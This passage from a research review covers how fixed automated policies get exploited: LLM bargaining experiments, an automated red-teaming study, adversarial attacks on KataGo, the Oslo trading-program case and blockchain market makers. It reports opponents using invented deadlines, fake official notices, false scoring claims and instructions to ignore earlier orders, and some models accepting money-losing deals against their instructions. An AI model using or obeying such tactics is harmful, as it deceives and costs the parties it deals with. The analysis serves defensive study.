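The same paper includes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. When the researchers gave exact values and costs to only one side, that side's share of the gains rose with all four models they tested.

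### Which differences in design matter

| Experiment | What the informed side knew | How the sides set the terms | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | The other side's limit | Both name prices at once, up to six rounds | The uninformed side |
| Cosentino and colleagues | A ranking of the other side's priorities | Offers and counteroffers on ten terms | The buyer, whichever side was informed |
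| Huang and colleagues, bargaining | The purchaser's limit, urgency and lack of alternatives | Supplier speaks first, up to ten rounds | The informed supplier |
| Erdogan and colleagues, one offer | The other side's limit | One price, then yes or no | An informed seller gains if it names the price |
| Erdogan and colleagues, auction | All values and costs | One sealed price each | The informed side gains |

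Private knowledge seems to help most reliably when the informed side can make an offer that the other side cannot counter. A seller who knows the buyer's limit and makes the only offer can ask for just under that limit. In longer negotiations, the uninformed side can counter with an extreme offer, and the final price tends to follow the opening offers.

The supplier that did well over ten rounds fits this pattern less well. It always spoke first, and its purchaser had no stated cost range to use for choosing an extreme counteroffer. The supplier also knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, which is a strong cue to hold out. A ranked list of priorities provides neither that kind of cue nor a single number to aim for.

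No study changes these features one at a time, so this explanation is tentative. In preliminary runs by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, alternating offers gave similar results to simultaneous ones, which suggests that the order of moves is not the full explanation. The choice of model also matters, since with the smaller Qwen3-8B, sellers did better than buyers whichever side was informed.

### When both sides know more

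In their main experiments, Erdogan and colleagues give the extra information to everyone. In one game, two agents swap goods. Each knows how much it values its own and the other's goods, and learns either how the other side ranks them or exactly how much the other side values them. The table shows what share of the largest possible total gain the agents achieved over 90 markets:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
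|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

In this table, the models that already found nearly all the gains using rankings did worse with exact values, while the models that were missing good trades did better. With exact values, an agent can see which swaps are worth making, but also how much it can demand. GPT-6 Sol used them to make more counteroffers that raised its own gain and lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

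With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values raised the total gain with nine of the ten models.

The auction produced the largest losses. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact values than with rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%. If a seller with a cost of 20 and a buyer with a limit of 70 both know these values, the seller may ask for 60 and the buyer may bid 30. They can't revise their prices, so they miss a trade worth 50 between them.

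When bargaining over a single item allowed only one offer, exact information mostly magnified the advantage of making it. With GPT-5.1, sellers who made the offer took 97.3% of the gain from completed deals, up from 68.8% when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. Sellers who received the offer got 0.4%, down from 27.4%. With six messages, most models divided the gain more evenly, but Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 98.7%.

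### Setting an agent's patience in advance

The agents in these studies were barely committed to a policy. A prompt gave each agent a role and a goal, but the model could reason afresh about every offer. Liang and Xu come closer to testing commitment because their prompts set a fixed numerical value for the agent's patience, which affects every decision it makes.

In their game, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The prompt gives each agent a discount factor, the fraction of its payoff it keeps for each further round of talks. At 0.9, a deal is worth 10% less if it comes one round later, and at 0.4 it is worth 60% less.

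Bargaining theory gives this number great weight. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties with no private information take turns making offers for as long as they like. If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the other party δ₂, the first proposer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The proposer's share is 53% when both factors are 0.9. It falls to 16% if the proposer's own factor drops to 0.4, and rises to 94% if the other party's factor drops to 0.4 instead.

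Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in all, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their main design varied four factors. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that these factors explained, and the model's capability, the level of demand and who proposed first accounted for the other 10%.

Results also differed widely between providers. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. The buyer always had the private information, so that information alone did not determine which side got the larger share.

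An owner can set the number in the prompt freely, regardless of the real loss from delay, because a round of messages between two models takes seconds. This seems like an easy way to make an agent tougher, although the best setting depended on the model and its role. In the experiment, however, both agents received both numbers as facts. A real counterparty would have to infer the agent's patience from its words and behaviour, and might not believe them. A number in a prompt also doesn't bind the agent as a contract or a fixed program would.

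### Deals worse than no deal

Most of these results concern how a gain is divided, not exploitation in the strict sense. But some models accept deals that are worse than refusing, even without special pressure. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models Liang and Xu tested agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest.

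Erdogan and colleagues found that a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, also tried to accept losing prices. It did so 13 times in 270 bargaining games, and their software blocked each attempt. In its written explanations for 11 of those attempts, the model had recommended rejecting the offer. One buyer with a limit of $41.40 tried to accept a price of $55 after calculating that it would lose $13.60.

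An opponent trained for profit can exploit such lapses. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each copy with its share of the gain and giving it nothing when a deal failed. When a trained seller faced an untrained buyer, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

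The price in this game never exceeds the buyer's bid, so a buyer can overpay only by bidding above its own limit. The seller raised prices by a similar amount when it didn't know the buyer's limit, so it didn't need inside knowledge. It had learned in training how this particular buyer reacted to aggressive offers. It closed fewer deals than before, but its average gain still rose because those deals were much better for it.

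The trained sellers' honesty ratings fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points on the four-point scale, although their training did not reward lying. Messages mainly helped the more aggressive seller close deals. Without them, it charged similar prices but completed 30% of its negotiations instead of 76%. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the outcomes favoured the seller, and the model completed fewer deals than the untrained version. These results come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, so stronger buyers may hold their limits better.

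### An opponent that has practised

Few of the opponents in these experiments could study the agent they faced, but Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Profit is the Red Team*. GPT-5.2 played the opponent, while the target model and its prompt stayed fixed. A search program wrote variants of the opponent's prompt, played each against the target and kept the ones that earned the most. It repeated this five times, with at most 60 variants in all.

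Only profit guided the search. The opponent could not see the target's private figures or read its code, but it could learn by trial and error how the target responded. This resembles the repeated testing of a shopping agent in the mock store described earlier.

The two sides played four games, each lasting at most ten turns:

- They divide 100 units, and taking part in a deal costs each side 30. Either side can make offers.
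- The opponent tries to rent equipment that is worth 80 to it and costs the target 40 to provide.
- Both submit one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to each of them, and the higher bidder pays its own bid.
- Both contribute to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If they raise too little, they get their money back.

The table gives the opponent's average profit before and after practice, over 20 games in each condition:

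| Target | Dividing 100 | Rental | Auction | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
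| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

A deal in the first, second or fourth game creates at most 40 units of combined profit. If the opponent averages more than 40, the target must be losing money, although it could get 0 by refusing. In the first game, this happened to every target except GPT-5.2, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 units on average.

GPT-5.2 was exploited, although it appears not to have been. It lost an average of 13.1 while the opponent gained 39.1, which implies that it rejected about seven of the 20 deals and lost about 20 units on each of the others.

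In the project game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost of 100 every time for something worth 70 to it. The auction harmed the same model less. Its opponent usually won the item for almost nothing, but losing bidders pay nothing, so the model only missed out on a possible gain.

Many of the opponent's messages looked like normal negotiation. It invented deadlines, opened with extreme offers, claimed to have reached a spending cap and asked the target for its lowest price. Wang and colleagues stress that a filter designed to detect conventional attacks might not flag such messages. But the tactics they list also include false explanations of the scoring, messages posing as official notices, and instructions to ignore earlier orders. The losses therefore do not show how much ordinary-looking bargaining can achieve by itself.

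To build a defence, the researchers then showed each target model its own most damaging games, asked it to write a short list of rules for avoiding the same mistakes, and added those rules to its prompt. Against the same opponent, all six models then made a profit in the first game, averaging between 1.6 and 9.3 units, compared with the 20 an even split would have given them.

That test favours the defence, because the opponent had practised against the old prompt. In preliminary tests with opponents that practised again, most of the repaired models still resisted them, but some needed further rounds of repair. A separate program that blocked any share below 30 would prevent losses in the first game whatever the opponent wrote, but it would not help the agent win a larger share of the gain.

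## Have fixed automated policies been exploited in practice?

People and programs were practising against fixed automated policies well before language models were used to bargain. The best-documented cases involve game-playing programs and trading software, whose rules stayed the same while opponents studied them.

### Robots that lost to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned games such as sumo wrestling by self-play, with each robot training against earlier versions of its opponent. They froze one robot's policy and rewarded a new opponent for beating it. The new opponent could see the frozen robot's actions but not its weights, and it trained for less than 3% as long as the robot had.

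In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while a specially trained one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing this made the runner fall over. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone did not have this effect.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical starting position instead. This runner beat the trained blocker 99% of the time, but did worse than before against the ordinary one. Hiding the trained blocker helped because the runner's fixed response to seeing it was so bad. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent responds correctly to what it learns.

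Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have reflected poor play in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but could not read its weights.

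Their first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without looking ahead. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

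The researchers then trained a new attacker against the amended program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

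This attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Both players see the whole board, so the attacker had no private information about the game. Its only advantage was knowing how KataGo responds. A Go program cannot refuse to play, but a perfect player would at least break even if it played each colour equally often. KataGo did far worse.

People can use the method too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Without further training, the software attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An attacker can therefore practise on a publicly available program and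 use what it learns against a private one.

### How well the defences worked

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo looked ahead even slightly. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games.

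Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others, training new attackers against each. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, adds a result for the December 2023 program with a larger search. The table shows how the ring attack fared:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
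| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 program. An attacker could induce the program to give away two stones for no reason. That attacker won 91% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but did much worse against deeper searches.

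The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not end the attacks. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker with less than 5% of KataGo's computing budget still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

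Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But an attacker needs only one attack that the defender can't resist. Tseng and colleagues suggest training the program against a much larger collection of attacks, or letting it update itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it, although updating would mean giving up part of its commitment to a fixed policy.

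### What knowledge of a policy is worth

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the value of knowing an opponent's policy. The researchers collected 75 programs that play five games and asked twelve language models to reconstruct each program's code from its behaviour. The models could watch the program play and write test opponents to provoke informative moves. They started from a simple program and closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between its actions and the target's.

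Five models then wrote strategies to beat 20 of these programs. Each model won more often with the reconstructed code than with only the rules of the game, and more often still with the true code. Models that did badly without the code gained the most from it, while stronger models found good strategies through repeated play without it. Programs that played well were no harder to reconstruct. However, the programs never adapted or tried to hide their strategies, so the results may overstate how easily a model could work out the strategy of an opponent that did.

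Knowing an opponent's policy helps much less when that policy is close to an equilibrium. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker system that adapts to its opponent. By adapting, the system gained 0.82 big blinds per hand against the most reckless of twelve fixed opponents (a big blind is a standard forced bet). The average gain was 0.11, and the system lost 0.05 against near-equilibrium play.

This is why designers of game-playing programs often aim for equilibrium play, and why a minimax rule is safe to publish. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a form of chess in which each player sees only part of the board. Obscuro occasionally loses within two moves, even to a beginner who happens to try the right opening. These losses do not make it exploitable, because an opponent who keeps trying the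 opening also takes a risk each time.

A fixed policy can fail with a partner as well as against an opponent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy that had learned a cooperative cooking game by playing with itself. It scored 240 when paired with itself, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The policy had learned to depend on the two cooks always moving around each other clockwise, which the new partner did not do.

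### Two traders and a pricing program

In 2007, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently noticed a pattern in the prices of some rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Most of the quotes came from a program run by the brokerage firm Timber Hill. The program offered to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one so that the firm could earn the difference. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

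According to the judgment of Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, the program's flaw was that it raised its buying and selling prices by the same rule whenever someone bought shares from it, however few they bought. The traders first bought a fairly large holding, then several small lots that each pushed the prices up further, and finally sold everything back to the program at its raised buying price.

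Suppose the program buys at 99 and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after every sale and lowers them by 1 after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then four lots of 10 at 102, 103, 104 and 105, for a total of 105,140. The program's buying price is now 104. The trader sells it 1,000 shares at that price and the other 40 at 103, receives 108,120, and makes 2,980 in a few minutes.

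The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model also raises its prices after a sale, because the buyer may know something the dealer doesn't. But Timber Hill's program reacted as strongly to an order for ten shares as to one for a thousand, so the traders could raise its prices cheaply without knowing anything about the companies. The trick worked only when few other people were trading the shares, because other orders would have disturbed the pattern.

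Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances of this and the other with 30, all between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, although some attempts lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. Timber Hill's program kept applying its rule, although court-appointed experts later observed that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would have understood it and adapted.

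In October 2010, Oslo's district court gave the two men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner. A presentation published by Finanstilsynet (2010), Norway's financial regulator, quotes the court's reasoning. The men were charged with misleading the market, and the court held that they had done so by misleading Timber Hill. The men argued that their trades were real, that they had given no false information, and that they had helped the market by driving out an inefficient participant.

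An appeals court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecution's appeal in May 2012. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation by the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012) reports that all five appeal judges agreed the men's trading fit the law's wording on market manipulation. Three voted to acquit under a general principle that conduct can fit the wording of an offence without being wrongful enough to punish. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* adds that the court considered the men's openness and experts' opinion that such trading was accepted practice. Knudsen also asked whether people were now free to manipulate a market when their counterparty was a robot, and noted that the majority had been in doubt and the minority had disagreed.

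### Market makers that nobody can reprogram

An automated market maker is a program on a blockchain that holds two assets and exchanges one for the other by a fixed formula. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Uniswap v2, whose code is public and under a thousand lines long. Timber Hill could have changed its program, but nobody, including the creator, can modify Uniswap v2's code once it is on the blockchain.

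The simplest kind is a constant-product pool. If it holds x units of a cryptocurrency and y dollars, it accepts any trade that keeps

x · y = k

where k is a constant, leaving fees aside. Its price for a very small trade is y/x.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, so its price is $100. The price on a large exchange then jumps to $121. The pool doesn't receive this new price, so it still offers coins from $100 upwards. A trader who has seen the new price buys coins until the pool's price also reaches $121. By then the pool holds about 909 coins and $110,000. The trader has paid $10,000 for about 91 coins worth $11,000 on the exchange, so the pool's depositors have lost $1,000 compared with selling the coins there.

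Milionis and colleagues call this difference loss-versus-rebalancing. The comparison is with a portfolio that always holds as many coins as the pool but makes every trade at the current market price. For a constant-product pool, a short calculation gives the size of the loss. If the price rises by a small fraction r, the pool sells about r/2 of its coins, at an average price about r/2 below the new one. Coins make up half of the pool's value V, so the loss is

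V/2 × r/2 × r/2 = V · r²/8

A fall in price causes the same loss, because the pool then buys coins for more than they are worth. If σ is the daily volatility of the price, the expected loss per day is σ²/8 of the pool's value, so doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. At a volatility of 5%, a pool worth $100 million would lose about 0.031% of its value, or $31,000, a day. Over a year, it would lose about 11%.

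The Norwegian traders' method would not work on such a pool. Small purchases barely move its price, and anyone who buys coins and immediately sells them back gets their money back, minus fees. Everyone can read the formula, so knowing it gives nobody an advantage over other traders. Traders profit by knowing the current market price before the pool's price catches up.

Depositors earn fees in return, mostly from people who trade for other reasons. At a fee of 0.3% per trade, those people need to trade about $10.4 million a day to cover the loss in the example. The pool is exploited in the strict sense only if the fees fall short, because depositors would then have done better with the comparison portfolio.

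Depositors may find it hard to tell whether fees cover their losses to better-informed traders. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Milionis and colleagues studied Uniswap v2's pool of ether and USDC, a digital dollar. Changes in the price of ether accounted for more than 99.991% of the variance in depositors' returns. The pool often gained or lost over $10 million in a day, which hid the much steadier effect of fees and losses to better-informed traders. These figures measure variation, so they do not show whether the fees covered the losses. Several groups are now building market makers to reduce such losses.

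### Guidance for agents that deal across companies

Some companies already let AI agents negotiate with outsiders. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, report that Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, and that HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates. The other side is still mostly human in both cases, but Reid and colleagues expect more agents to deal with each other. Australia's industry department commissioned the guidance from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and it was published in August 2026.

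The guidance lists "policy exploitation" among the ways such dealings can fail. An agent finds a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it. This is easiest when the agent has better information or greater capability. Reid and colleagues classify policy exploitation as deceptive bargaining, along with making false claims and building trust in order to betray it later. But exploiting a policy need not involve deception in the ordinary sense. KataGo's attackers, for instance, made only legal moves that KataGo could see.

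This may be why the proposed safeguards suit lies and broken promises better than flawed policies:

| Who provides it | Safeguard | Likely effect on someone exploiting a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Human approval of irreversible or high-value deals | Prevents large single losses, but can miss a series of small ones |
| The agreement between companies | Standards of conduct | Helps if the standards cover the tactic; the Norwegian judges split over one |
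| The agreement between companies | Arbitration and time to cancel | Can reverse a loss once somebody notices it |
| Shared infrastructure | Binding promises, such as smart contracts | Can make a flawed policy permanent, as with market makers |
| Shared infrastructure | Records of past conduct | Deters repeat offenders who cannot change identity |
| Shared infrastructure | Proof of claims without revealing private details | None if the opponent makes no claims |

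The list includes no safeguard for finding the flaw before a counterparty does. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends that companies jointly attack their own systems to see whether malicious instructions can spread between agents. Companies could test bargaining policies the same way, by training an opponent to profit from them. People had used and studied KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited either of the weaknesses that their trained attackers found.

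### How far the lessons extend

KataGo's losses show that a fixed policy can play very well against ordinary opponents and still be vulnerable to an opponent that has studied it. Tseng and colleagues consider Go unusually favourable to a defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the program trains against opponents from the start. An attacker has many more options against an agent that reads messages from strangers.

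A general agent also has defences that a Go program lacks. It can leave a negotiation, notice that a customer keeps making strange small purchases, or ask its owner for help. But it may not use them. In the bargaining experiments, some of the language models accepted deals that lost them money, even though they were free to refuse.

An agent is also easier to exploit when attackers can test it freely. KataGo's attackers could play as many games as they liked against a private copy. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can limit or charge for repeated trials, watch for suspicious patterns, and change the agent between deals. These measures would slow down an attacker that needs millions of games, but they would do little against someone like Larsen, who needed only a few trades. They also cannot stop an attacker from practising on a similar model that is free to download.

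There is no comparable public case involving two companies' language-model agents. This absence is only weak evidence that such exploitation is rare, because few of these agents deal with each other yet and, as Reid and colleagues point out, incident databases record failures only after they become public. A company whose agent keeps accepting slightly bad prices may never notice, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone.
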